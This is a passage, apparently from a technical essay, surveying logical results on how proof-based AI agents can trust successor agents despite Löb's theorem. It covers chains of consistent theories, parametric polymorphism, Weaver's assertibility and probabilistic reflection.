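*Waterfall Truth Predicates* combines such a hierarchy with the condition about ZF. There is a truth predicate for each n, which applies to sentences that contain only predicates with higher numbers. Each sentence in Yablo's list states that all later ones are false, and the resulting theory proves that every sentence in the list is false. If the nth sentence were true, all later sentences would be false. The next sentence would then be false, but it would also be true, because all the sentences after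 it would be false. From outside the theory, we can conclude from these proofs that every sentence in the list is true. If the theory could prove this too, it would be inconsistent. A reply to the post argues that a version of Hilton's proof shows the theory is consistent.

In both settings, indices and conditions replace a contradiction with a false belief, which is harder to notice. The harm this does depends on the agent's goal. If ZF is consistent, an agent that only wants the world never to be destroyed can safely act on proofs in any theory of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain. But for such a goal, the agent needs to trust its successor only about Π1 sentences, and an endless chain with trust limited to those sentences need not have false theorems.

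## Chains of successors with limited trust

An agent that only wants the world never to be destroyed can require less than full trust in its successor's theory. It could prove that the theory is consistent, 1-consistent or 2-consistent, and each of these covers more goals than the one before. There are endless chains of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is consistent, and others in which each proves that the next is 1-consistent. For 2-consistency, every such chain that a computer can list has false theorems.

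### Each theory proves the next consistent

At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein modified the chain of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff so that each theory vouches only for the consistency of the next. Fallenstein defines the theories as follows:

T_n = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, PA can confirm the condition for any particular n, so each T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent.

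Hilton's proof shows that T_0 is consistent if ZFC is, with one change: if ZFC were inconsistent, T_0 would amount to PA with finitely many rounds of consistency statements added, instead of PA with finitely many layers of reflection.

As in the earlier chain, all the later theories are then consistent too. But these theories are also sound, because the only axiom that T_n adds to PA is a conditional whose conclusion, that T_(n+1) is consistent, is true. The earlier proof that each theory has the false theorem "ZF is inconsistent" no longer works, because it required each theory to trust the next about that sentence, which is Σ1.

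The chain works for any Π1 goal. PA proves that T_(n+1) would be inconsistent if it had a false Π1 theorem. So if Safe(b) is Π1, T_n proves, for every action b, that if T_(n+1) proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) holds. The parent agent could not justify this step when its successor reasoned in the parent's own theory.

Someone who would rather not rely on ZFC can replace the condition with "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T_0". PA then proves that if T_0 is inconsistent, T_0 is equivalent to PA plus finitely many iterated consistency statements. So anyone who believes that all such extensions of PA are consistent can accept the whole chain.

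The theories still get weaker along the chain, since T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent and T_(n+1) does not. But Fallenstein points out that the loss is small by one standard measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal. On the most common definition, a theory's ordinal is the limit of the computable orderings that the theory proves to have no infinite descending sequence. These ordinals never rise along the chain and cannot fall forever, so they eventually stop changing. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal the ordinal of PA. The conjecture is true on this definition because, as Walsh notes, adding true sentences from a class that includes all arithmetical ones does not change the ordinal.

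Logicians had known for decades that such chains exist. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a computer could list a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that it could, even with sound theories. They also showed that PA can't prove, in a single proof covering every n, that T_n proves T_(n+1) consistent, which is the limit from the previous section.

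In Fallenstein's chain, even T_0 cannot prove that every theory proves the next one consistent. If n coded a contradiction in ZFC, T_n would be plain PA, which cannot prove T_(n+1) consistent unless PA is inconsistent. A proof in T_0 that every theory proves the next one consistent would therefore also show that ZFC is consistent, and T_0 is too weak to show that. So the first agent can approve its successor, but it cannot prove that every later agent will be able to do the same.

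### Each theory proves the next 1-consistent

An agent that wants a button pressed at some time, or every request answered, needs its successor's theory to be 1-consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed an endless chain for this level. Let E_0 be elementary arithmetic, and let E_(k+1) be elementary arithmetic + "E_k is 1-consistent". The nth theory in their chain is elementary arithmetic plus this sentence φ_n:

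some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence, and E_(p−n) is 1-consistent.

(If p is smaller than n, we read p − n as 0.) Since IΣ2 is sound, no ordinary number fits the description of p, so p exists only in nonstandard models. The layers of trust therefore never run out, even though the agents believe that they have a finite number of layers, p, and that each generation uses up one.

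To see that each theory proves the next 1-consistent, we reason in elementary arithmetic + φ_n.

1. The number p is greater than n. For each number up to n, elementary arithmetic can check whether it codes a proof in IΣ2 of a Σ1 sentence. If it does, that sentence is true, so elementary arithmetic proves it.
2. So p − n is at least 1, and one axiom of E_(p−n) says that E_(p−n−1) is 1-consistent.
3. "p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence" amounts to a true Π1 sentence about p. E_(p−n) is 1-consistent, so it stays 1-consistent when we add this sentence.
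4. The resulting theory proves φ_(n+1). So elementary arithmetic + φ_(n+1) is 1-consistent.

The theories are 1-consistent. IΣ2 proves by induction that every E_k is 1-consistent, so IΣ2 + "IΣ2 is not Σ1-sound" proves every φ_n. That theory is 1-consistent for the same reason that PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" is.

Each theory in this chain has a false Σ2 theorem, that IΣ2 is not Σ1-sound. An agent with a Σ1 or Π2 goal can tolerate this, but it does not have to. A more general construction by Łełyk and Walsh gives a chain of sound theories. They use a theory weaker than ZFC, but the idea is easier to follow with ZFC. Assume that ZFC is 1-consistent, and let T_n be PA plus this axiom:

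if every Σ1 sentence that ZFC proves with a proof coded by a number up to n is true, then T_(n+1) is 1-consistent.

For each particular n, the condition is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it, and T_n proves that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent. As before, the proof that the theories are sound works backwards from a supposed failure.

1. We reason in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is not 1-consistent. Let n be the first number for which the condition fails.
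2. The extra axiom of T_n is then trivially true, so T_n is sound. That makes the extra axiom of T_(n−1) true, so T_(n−1) is sound as well, and so on back to T_0.
3. ZFC has now proved that if T_0 is not 1-consistent, ZFC is 1-consistent.
4. We step outside ZFC and suppose that T_0 really is not 1-consistent. This is a true Σ2 sentence, and ZFC together with it proves that ZFC is 1-consistent. By Beklemishev's theorem, no true Σ2 sentence can help a 1-consistent theory to prove its own 1-consistency.
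5. So T_0 is 1-consistent and its Π2 theorems are true, including "T_1 is 1-consistent". The same argument applies to T_1 and every later theory. All the extra axioms are therefore true, and every T_n is sound.

### Why 2-consistency is too much

Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem that no such chain exists for 2-consistency is about what the theories prove about one another. The theories in the sound chain above are all 2-consistent, but they don't prove that the next one is. Let D be the sentence "some program lists theories containing PA, the first theory is 2-consistent, and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent". The proof of the theorem shows that D would prove its own consistency.

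1. We reason in PA + D. Let T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on be a chain of the kind that D describes, and drop T_0 from it.
2. In the shortened chain, each theory still contains PA and proves the next 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence, because it says that for every n there are certain proofs.
3. T_0 is 2-consistent, so we can add this sentence to T_0 without a contradiction.
4. T_0 also proves that T_1, the first theory of the shortened chain, is 2-consistent. So T_0 with the added sentence proves D.
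5. Since T_0 contains PA, it follows that PA + D is consistent.
6. PA + D has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes D, and since PA is sound, D is false.

In this version of the theorem, only T_0 has to be 2-consistent. It applies to the part of a chain that starts at any T_n, so no theory in such a chain is 2-consistent. The button argument led to the same conclusion.

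Line 2 explains why the limit falls where it does. The *hand-over proof* at step n is the proof in T_n that T_(n+1) is consistent, or 1-consistent, or 2-consistent. The argument adds to T_0 the statement that all later hand-over proofs exist, and T_0 has to be consistent with that statement. How much this requires of T_0 depends on what kind of sentence the statement is.

If PA proves the statement, so does T_0, and T_0 only has to be consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh use this to give a new proof of the second half of the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. In an intermediate case, the length of the hand-over proofs is bounded by a provably total function f, meaning one that PA proves has a value for every input. We can then say that for every n, one of the finitely many texts of up to f(n) characters is a hand-over proof. This is Π1, so T_0 only has to be 1-consistent.

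| What is true of the hand-over proofs | Trust that no endless chain can have |
|---|---|
| PA proves that they all exist. | consistency or more |
| They exist, and a provably total function limits their length. | 1-consistency or more |
| They exist. | 2-consistency or more |

The table assumes that a computer can list the chain and that the first theory has the property in question.

The button argument does not rule out chains with 1-consistency, because each agent in the argument relies on its successor's theory for a Σ2 sentence, and 1-consistency guarantees only that the theory's Σ1 and Π2 theorems are true.

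If the agents instead reason in one of the chains of sound theories, somebody presses the button. Suppose that no agent after agent i presses it. Then agent i + 1 does not, so by its rule T_(i+1) proves that a later agent will. Since T_(i+1) is sound, a later agent presses the button, which contradicts the supposition. This is the same argument that led the fully trusting agents to wait. We can use it because we know that the theories are sound, but agent i cannot, because T_i does not prove that T_(i+1) is right about Σ2 sentences.

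### Agents with a time limit

With a time limit on the agents' searches, the sentence in the button argument is only Σ1. Suppose agent i looks only at proofs of up to f(i) characters, where f is provably total, and presses the button if none of them shows that a later agent will press it. Then 1-consistency is enough to prove L(i), the sentence "some agent after agent i presses the button":

1. T_i proves that agent i + 1 finishes its search. Either that agent presses the button, and L(i) is true, or it has found a proof of L(i+1) in T_(i+1).
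2. T_i proves that T_(i+1) is 1-consistent. So in the second case L(i+1) is true, and L(i) follows from it.

Every T_i therefore proves L(i). An agent waits only if it finds its proof within the limit. If all the agents found their proofs and waited, L(i) would be false, which would threaten the chains of 1-consistent theories. Most of the proof has nearly the same length for every i, and only the hand-over proof can grow.

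If a provably total function limits the length of the hand-over proofs, the designers can choose a slightly larger function as f. Every agent then finds its proof and waits, so nobody presses the button and every T_i has a false Σ1 theorem. This happens in the chain of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, where a hand-over requires only routine checking of numbers up to i. So the argument against 1-consistency needs a provable limit on the length of the hand-over proofs, as in the second row of the table.

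If every theory in the chain is 1-consistent, then L(i) is true for every i, because L(i) is a Σ1 sentence that T_i proves. Infinitely many agents therefore press the button, each because it ran out of time before reaching the proof. The agents that do find a proof are right to wait.

The designers could try to give every agent enough time by basing f on the measured hand-over proofs. These proofs exist, so a program can find and measure each one. But PA cannot prove that this f has a value for every input, so T_i needs a separate proof that agent i + 1 finishes its search. Without a shortcut, that proof has to work through the calculation of f(i+1), and it must fit within f(i). Agent i would then need a higher limit than agent i + 1, which would need a higher limit than agent i + 2, and so on. An endless chain cannot meet this requirement, because whole numbers cannot decrease for ever.

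So an endless line of agents can require much more work for one goal than for another. In Fallenstein's chain, the hand-over at step n only requires checking that the number n does not code a contradiction in ZFC. At step 1,000,000, this means checking one seven-digit number. In a chain of 1-consistent theories containing PA, the hand-over proofs are longer than 2^n characters at infinitely many steps. The same is true if 2^n is replaced by a tower of n twos, or by any other provably total function. In the sound chain above, this is because T_n has to prove every Σ1 sentence that ZFC proves with a proof coded by a number up to n. ZFC can have a short proof that a program halts even if it runs for an extremely long time, and PA may have no short proof of this.

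### Chains that no computer can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether the limit at 2-consistency still holds for more complicated sequences, such as those a computer could list if it had the answers to the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. A formula τ(n, k) can mean that the sentence with code k is an axiom of T_n, or that program k lists the axioms of T_n. In both cases, T_n must prove that whatever theory τ describes for n + 1 is 2-consistent.

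| What τ describes | An endless chain exists for some | No endless chain exists for any |
|---|---|---|
| the axioms of each theory | Π1 formula | Σ1 formula |
| a program for each theory | Π2 formula | Σ2 formula |

The same pattern holds for m-consistency with any larger m, with correspondingly more complex formulas. The proof above explains the difference. With a Σ1 description of the axioms or a Σ2 description of the programs, "each theory proves the next 2-consistent" is a Π2 sentence, so a 2-consistent T_0 cannot contradict it if it is true. With the descriptions in the middle column, the sentence is Π3, and T_0 may contradict it even if it is true.

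The chains that do exist come from the construction used for 1-consistency. T_n is PA plus the axiom "T_(n+1) is 2-consistent" if a certain strong theory proves only true Σ2 sentences with proofs coded by numbers up to n. Otherwise T_n is just PA. This condition is Σ2, so to describe the axioms with a Π1 formula, Łełyk and Walsh use a version of Craig's trick. They join k copies of the axiom with "and", where k codes witnesses for the condition. The witnesses can then be read from the axiom's length, and only a Π1 check remains. Suzuki and Yokoyama show that the trick needs collection, the principle that if every number below some limit has a witness, one bound covers all those witnesses. PA proves every instance of collection, but weaker theories may not.

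These chains are less useful to an agent than they may seem. The proviso is always true, so each T_n amounts to PA plus one sentence, and a computer could easily list these sentences. This does not contradict the theorem about listable chains, because T_n proves only that the theory fitting the description is 2-consistent. T_n may be unable to prove that PA plus the next sentence fits the description, because that depends on a Σ2 condition. A parent that reads its successor's code sees the actual axioms and would have to prove that they are 2-consistent.

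Łełyk and Walsh also consider the stricter requirement that T_n proves the 2-consistency of the actual program for T_(n+1). They show that no sequence with a Σ2 description meets this requirement if each theory also proves that some program fits the description of the next theory.

### Trust about sets of numbers

If trust extends further, to Π11 sentences, the way the chain is described no longer matters. A Π11 sentence has the form "for every set X of numbers", followed by an arithmetical condition on X. One example is the claim that a certain computable ordering has no infinite descending sequence, which an agent needs before it can safely repeat reflection along that ordering. A theory needs set variables to express such sentences, and the usual starting point is ACA0, which proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA.

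*Reflection Ranks via Infinitary Derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) gives a short proof that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀ in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. A computer must be able to list the axioms of each theory, but the sequence itself can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof follows the one for 2-consistency, with "some set codes a chain" in place of "some program lists a chain". For any such sequence, the statement about the shortened chain then begins with "there is a set", and a Π¹₁-sound theory is consistent with every true sentence of that form.

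Every line of successors with this kind of trust therefore has a last agent. Each theory has a rank, an ordinal larger than the ranks of all the theories that it proves to be Π11-sound, so the rank falls with every hand-over. Pakhomov and Walsh show that the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal for Π11-sound theories that contain a base slightly stronger than ACA0. Adding α layers of this reflection to ACA0 gives a theory of rank α. As with the theories R_α, the agents start with a limited amount of trust that each hand-over reduces, however the chain is defined.

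The endless chains for consistency and 1-consistency depend on such definitions. According to Walsh, every known infinite descent in consistency strength uses self-reference or other logical tricks, whereas the theories mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered. Sy-David Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann report that people have called this "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". Nobody has precisely defined a natural theory, so there is no general theorem to prove.

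Pakhomov and Lazar (2026), in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering*, prove that consistency strength well-orders one large family of theories. These theories lie between ACA0 and a much stronger theory called Bar Induction, and are built by applying a few reflection principles and related operations finitely many times. The family includes several standard theories. If every successor's theory is chosen from this family, the chain must therefore be finite, even if each agent only has to prove that the next agent's theory is consistent.

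## Changing what counts as a licence to act

In all these chains, the theory changes from one agent to the next. Designers can instead give every agent the same theory, accept that it cannot prove its own soundness, and change what an agent must prove before it acts. Willard gave up part of arithmetic to get some self-trust, but here the agents keep all of PA.

### Four tests

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) discuss several things that a sensible agent should be able to do but that Löb's theorem makes difficult, and they give four tests for any design.

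1. Lasting trust: the agent can start an endless line of successors without the mathematics they trust shrinking below some fixed minimum.
2. Coherent belief about "all n": if the agent knows that each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on has a proof, it also accepts "for every n, φ(n)".
3. Trust in its own code: if the agent can show that its own program would eventually prove A, it can rely on A without running the program.
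4. Equal trust in an outside prover: a proof found by another machine that uses the same theory counts as much as one the agent finds itself.

An agent that reasons in PA and acts only on proofs it holds fails all four tests. Weaver showed that no consistent theory can pass the second test by proving all such general statements. The designs below therefore aim for the weaker goal of letting the agent act as if it had the missing proof.

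### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein proposed the first design in 2012, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The original proof contained an error, and the version here is repaired. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for many types of data. Here, a single theory works for every level of a hierarchy like R_0, R_1, R_2, ...

Fallenstein tests the idea on a game. In each round an opponent shows the player a computer program. The player can stop and keep the points won so far, self-destruct and lose everything, or accept the program. Accepting doubles the points, but the program then makes the player's choice in the next round. The opponent wants the player to self-destruct. So the player should accept a program only if it never self-destructs, accepts only programs that never self-destruct, and so on.

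Every program counts as safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for n + 1 steps if it never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for n steps.

The theory, which we can call P, consists of PA, a new name κ for some natural number, and one axiom for each formula φ(n), which may mention κ:

for every n, if κ > 0 and Prov_P(φ(n)), then φ(n) with κ − 1 in place of κ.

P refers to itself, like the inconsistent theory S that Löb's theorem ruled out. But P's axioms are true whichever number κ stands for, as we can show by induction. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails and the new axioms hold trivially. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is k, and let κ be k + 1. If P proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true when κ is k, because P's theorems follow from its axioms. So the new axioms are also true when κ is k + 1, since κ − 1 is then k.

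The agent cannot be sure that κ is above 0. If we added "κ > 0" to the axioms of P, the axiom for a sentence φ that doesn't mention κ would reduce to "if Prov_P(φ), then φ". By Löb's theorem, P would then prove every such sentence.

The agent looks for a proof in P, up to some enormous length, that the program on offer is safe for κ steps. If it finds one, it accepts the program, and otherwise it stops and keeps its points. P proves that this agent is itself safe for κ steps:

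1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Suppose κ > 0, and suppose the agent accepts a program p.
2. Then P proves "p is safe for κ steps".
3. By P's axiom for this formula, p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. The agent never self-destructs, and every program it accepts is safe for κ − 1 steps. So the agent is safe for κ steps.

This proof is short however long the agent's search is, so the agent finds it and accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts a version of itself with a longer search. Because P's theorems are true for every value of κ, any program the agent accepts is in fact safe for any number of steps.

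An easier way to get an agent to accept its copies is to have it accept any program it can prove equivalent to itself. In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, Yudkowsky objected that the solutions of this kind he had considered treat self-modification as a special case. If the agent built a copy of itself out of transistors, the copy would not get the special treatment. Fallenstein's agent applies the same rule to every program.

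### The case κ = 3

Suppose κ is 3 and agent A accepts a copy B, which accepts a copy C, which accepts a copy D. The statement "A is safe for 3 steps" covers the choices of A, B and C. The table shows why A's reasoning is correct.

| Value of κ | What P's axiom says about a program p that A accepts | Why this is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p is safe for 2 steps. | P's theorems are true when κ is 2. |
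| 2 | p is safe for 1 step. | P's theorems are true when κ is 1. |
| 1 | p is safe for 0 steps. | Every program is. |
| 0 | nothing | |

This resembles the finite line that starts in R_3 and ends in PA, except that when B takes over, it proves the same theorem in the same theory. B counts three steps from its own turn, so its theorem covers B, C and D. The value of κ drops only when an agent reasons about its successor, not when the turn passes to the next agent. The drop does no harm, because one step will have passed by the time the successor acts.

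### The cost of an unknown horizon

The agent can prove that its successors are safe for κ steps, but for all it knows κ is 0. It approves them even though it can't rule out that its line of successors goes wrong after step κ, because its licence to act only requires safety up to that step. We know that the same proof works for every κ, but the agent can't use this to prove that its successors are safe for ever.

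P also proves no more than PA about anything that does not involve κ. If we replace κ with 0 in every line of a P proof of such a sentence, each of the new axioms becomes trivial and we get a proof in PA. To remedy a similar weakness in its first version, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* suggests adding the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on. The resulting theory is consistent and as strong as all the theories R_k together. But P's own soundness axioms cover only proofs that do not use the additions, so an agent that acted on the stronger theory's proofs could not approve itself by the argument above.

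Goals with "eventually" fit badly. If the agent has to prove that a button gets pressed within κ steps, the proof must also hold when κ is 0, so somebody has to press the button at once. The agent never procrastinates, but it also cannot leave the button to a successor that needs time. (Fallenstein also worked on a version with ordinals for goals such as "do this eventually, but you may wait before setting a deadline".)

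Suppose the agent must prove that a plan earns at least as much as doing nothing over the next κ steps. It will also reject an investment whose early losses are recovered only after those κ steps.

For agents that give less weight to later rewards, Fallenstein and Soares found a licence that allows investments. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the weights have a finite sum. The agent must prove that the plan's total weighted reward is at least that of its fallback policy, which is the same as proving:

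for every s and t, what the plan earns up to step s, plus the most that anyone could earn after step s, is at least what the fallback earns up to step t.

If the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights are rational numbers that a program can compute, then a program can check this for any particular s and t. The whole sentence is therefore Π1, so the agent only needs to trust that its successor's theory is consistent. The agent can have this trust in Fallenstein's endless chain of sound theories, but it has to change its theory at every hand-over.

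A later proposal tried to remove the finite horizon from parametric polymorphism by letting κ stand for an ordinal. An agent could show that its line of successors is infinite by proving that κ is at least ω. It would need κ to be at least ω + 1 to know that its successor would also know this, and at least ω·2 to know that all its successors would. The proposal's proof replaced κ with its predecessor, as P's axioms do, but ω and other limit ordinals have no predecessor. The author noticed the error and withdrew the proposal.

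### Accepting weaker evidence

Fallenstein's design changes the sentence that the agent has to prove. Another approach keeps the sentence A but accepts weaker evidence for it. Weaver's machine could act on its assistant's report if its programmers let Prov_T(A) license any action that A licenses. They could also accept "T proves that T proves A", and so on for any number of layers.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* explains how this helps an agent that encounters an outside prover. Suppose the prover's screen shows a lemma, and the agent can prove that the lemma implies an action is safe. The agent knows that both the lemma and the implication are provable, so it can prove that the action's safety is provable, and it acts.

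But suppose the outside prover uses the same generous standard as the agent and displays any lemma it has proved with some number of layers of "T proves that" in front. The agent then learns only that the number of layers is some n, which matches no item on its list of licences. If the screen also shows n, the agent can act.

The post defends this behaviour with a story about a student who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor does. The advisor believes it because her own advisor did, and so on through an infinite past, and nobody has ever proved the theorem. The number on the screen prevents such an endless chain. A prover that relies on another prover's lemma with the number 1,584 must display at least 1,585, so anyone who traces the lemma back will reach an actual proof after finitely many steps.

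Another gap concerns the sentence "A or Prov_T(A)". In the interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser 2014), Weaver gives the example of an agent that must be sure a spaceship will never blow up (A) before building it. The agent has proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the ship will never blow up, and that if the hypothesis is false, there is a proof that the ship will never blow up. Either way the ship seems to be fine. But the agent doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true, so it has proved neither A nor Prov_T(A), and it may not build the ship. The problem arises here because A is a Π1 sentence. It could not arise for a Σ1 sentence, since PA proves that if such a sentence is true, it is provable.

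Ignoring the words "T proves that" altogether when deciding what a sentence licenses would go too far. Weaver rejects this because PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", a form of Gödel's second theorem. Removing "PA proves" from both clauses gives "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a licence that refers to itself. An action b is acceptable if Safe(b) holds, or if T proves that b is acceptable. They meant this to allow any number of layers of proof, as long as a proof of safety lies at the bottom. But by definition, if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves that b is acceptable, for every action b, including dangerous ones.

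*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from 2025, gets a similar definition to work by using "and" instead of "or". The goal is a program that accepts chocolate when offered it, and whose successors all do the same. A program counts as good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves to be good. The agent accepts chocolate and exactly those successors that T proves to be good. T proves that this agent is good, since both conditions are part of its design, so the agent accepts its own copy.

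To conclude that all the later successors accept chocolate, we need T to be right whenever it proves that a program is good. The statement that a program is good is Π2, so it is enough that T is Σ1-sound. The design is still fragile. The agent does not accept a program that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because T cannot infer "T proves that X is good" from "T proves that T proves that X is good". The post concludes that this design does not make the agent trust its own theory, and suggests that a better theory should take some lesson from parametric polymorphism.

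### Assertibility

Weaver wanted one principle that covers all these cases. His candidate is assertibility, a philosophical notion. A sentence is assertible if someone could justify it perfectly, by whatever argument, and not only by a proof in some fixed theory. He writes □A for "A is assertible", and A may itself contain □. The axioms are:

- □(A and B) exactly if □A and □B.
- □(A or B) exactly if □A or □B.
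- □(for every n, A(n)) exactly if, for every n, □A(n).
- If □A(n) for some n, then □(for some n, A(n)).
- If □(if A, then B) and □A, then □B.
- Capture: if A, then □A.

Weaver leaves "if □A, then A" off the list because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on this principle. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "A or not A" in general, although the theory still includes it for ordinary arithmetical sentences.

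Both restrictions are necessary. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false, and by capture "not L" is assertible. If the theory had "if □L, then L", the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so L would be both true and false. If the theory had "□L or not □L", it would prove that L and its negation are both assertible, and hence that 0 = 1 is assertible.

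To build the agent's theory, we start from a theory T that contains PA and add □, its axioms and induction for formulas that contain □. The last addition is an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting theory, T□, proves:

for every sentence A, if T□ proves A, then □A.

The proof shows, line by line, that every statement in a derivation is assertible. The last addition covers the other axioms, capture covers the last addition itself, and the axiom about "if A, then B" carries assertibility from earlier lines to later ones. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is □A rather than A.

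Weaver's licensing rule is that whenever A licenses an action, □A licenses it too. When the assistant reports that it has proved A in T□, the machine infers □A and acts. The agent can now also build the spaceship, because "A or provably A" implies □A. If A is true, □A follows by capture, and if A is provable, □A follows by the theorem.

### What the base theory must get right

If T is sound, the rule is safe in the sense that T□ never proves □A, □□A and so on for a false arithmetical sentence A. Weaver proves this by sorting false sentences into stages. False arithmetical sentences are at stage 0, □A counts as false one stage after A does, and no theorem of T□ is false at any stage.

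The agent needs more than consistency. If T is consistent, so is T□, because we can interpret □ as holding of every sentence. But if T is PA + "PA is inconsistent", then T□ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and so also in T□, and therefore proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The agent may then take any action that any sentence licenses.

Even ω-consistency is too weak. The theory PA + "PA is ω-inconsistent" is ω-consistent, yet it proves that, for some formula φ, PA proves φ(n) for every n and also proves that some number fails φ. So "some number fails φ" is assertible, and φ(n) is assertible for every n. By the axiom for "every", the statement that all numbers satisfy φ is then assertible, which makes 0 = 1 assertible. That axiom gives the agent coherent beliefs about "all n", but it also means the design cannot accommodate this kind of false belief.

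### Assertibility and successors

A parent that builds a successor has to approve actions that the successor has not yet chosen. Weaver mentions that the parent could avoid this by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which makes it only an assistant again. For successors that do act, he has each one accept a statement with one fewer box than its parent accepts, where □ means "it is provable that". Suppose an agent accepts □⁹A, which is A with nine boxes in front, as a licence to act. It can build a successor that accepts only □⁸A. If the successor proves □⁸A, then □⁸A is provable, so □⁹A holds and the parent's condition is met. All the agents use the same theory, but each hand-over removes a box, so none are left after nine.

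To get an endless line, Weaver adds names κ_1, κ_2, κ_3 and so on for numbers, with an axiom κ_i = κ_(i+1) + 1 for each i. Agent i may take an action if it can prove that the action leads to □^(κ_i) G, where G is the goal. Agent 1 reasons about agent 2 as follows:

1. Agent 2 will take some action, and only one that it has proved to lead to □^(κ_2) G.
2. What agent 2 has proved is assertible. By capture, it is also assertible that agent 2 takes the action.
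3. So □^(κ_2) G is assertible. That adds one box, which gives □^(κ_1) G.

No ordinary number can be κ_1, because we would have to be able to subtract 1 from it infinitely many times. But any proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, so adding them does not make the base theory inconsistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ_1 as an unspecified, very large number.

His two theorems, that provable sentences are assertible and that false ones are not, cannot both hold with the new axioms, though he assumes they do. For each n, the first n new axioms prove that κ_1 is at least n, and the theory can verify this for all n. If everything provable is assertible, then "κ_1 is at least n" is assertible for every n. By the axiom for "every", it is assertible that κ_1 is at least as large as every number. But κ_1 is a number, so it would have to be at least κ_1 + 1. So 0 = 1 is assertible, and so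 is the goal G under any positive number of boxes, which means every agent in the line may take any action.

Weaver himself calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks the problem of delegated action, as currently posed, is unlikely to have a standard solution. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he says that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had since made this precise in a theorem. He connects it with procrastination, since a copy of the agent might delegate in turn, and so on forever. He felt that the description of the problem was missing something essential. Of the approaches then available, he preferred parametric polymorphism, which Fallenstein later helped to build into a theorem prover.

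### How the two designs score

| Test | Parametric polymorphism | Assertibility, over a sound base theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting trust | passes, for safety over κ steps | fails; only finite lines work |
| Coherent belief about "all n" | loses one step | passes |
| Trust in its own code | loses one step | passes |
| Equal trust in an outside prover | loses one step | passes, if the prover reports the number of boxes |

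The lost step comes from P's axioms. If an outside prover reports a proof in P that an action is safe for κ steps, Fallenstein's agent can conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. With a successor, the missing step has already passed by the time the successor acts. With an outside prover, no time has passed, so the agent can act only if the prover has proved the action safe for κ + 1 steps. The same applies to proofs that the agent's own program would find.

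Weaver's rule does not solve the problem of the unlabelled screen. □A, □□A and so on each license the action, but "A with some number of boxes in front" does not, and T□ does not let the agent derive any of them from it.

Goodstein's theorem shows how the two agents differ on the second test. PA proves that every instance of the theorem is provable. From this proof, Fallenstein's agent can infer that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 if κ > 0, but it can't remove the condition. Weaver's agent, with PA as its base theory, can infer that Goodstein's theorem is assertible. It may therefore take any action that the theorem licenses, even though its theory does not prove the theorem.

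## Trust by probability instead of proof

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences does not need a proof before it acts, because it takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. It may build a successor without proving that everything the successor proves is true, as long as it expects the successor's beliefs to be accurate enough to act on.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proposes a reflection principle of this kind, that whatever a theory S proves has probability 1. The principle looks like global reflection and resembles Weaver's theorem that whatever is provable is assertible. But a sentence with probability 1 need not be true, so adding the principle to S might avoid a conflict with Gödel's theorem.

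### Self-knowledge within any margin

An agent that relies on its own later beliefs also needs to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how much of this self-knowledge an agent can have. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a way to get most of what Tarski's theorem rules out by using a "subjective probability" function instead of a truth predicate.

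Let T be a theory whose language includes a symbol Pr for the agent's own probabilities. The probabilities are coherent if we can spread a total weight of 1 over the models of T so that Pr(φ) is always the weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems of T then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. The reflection principle is:

for all rational numbers a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

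If the probability of φ is 0.62, the agent is certain (assigns probability 1) that it lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and between 0.6199 and 0.6201, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.62. Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then that inequality is true, because otherwise the agent would be certain that it is false.

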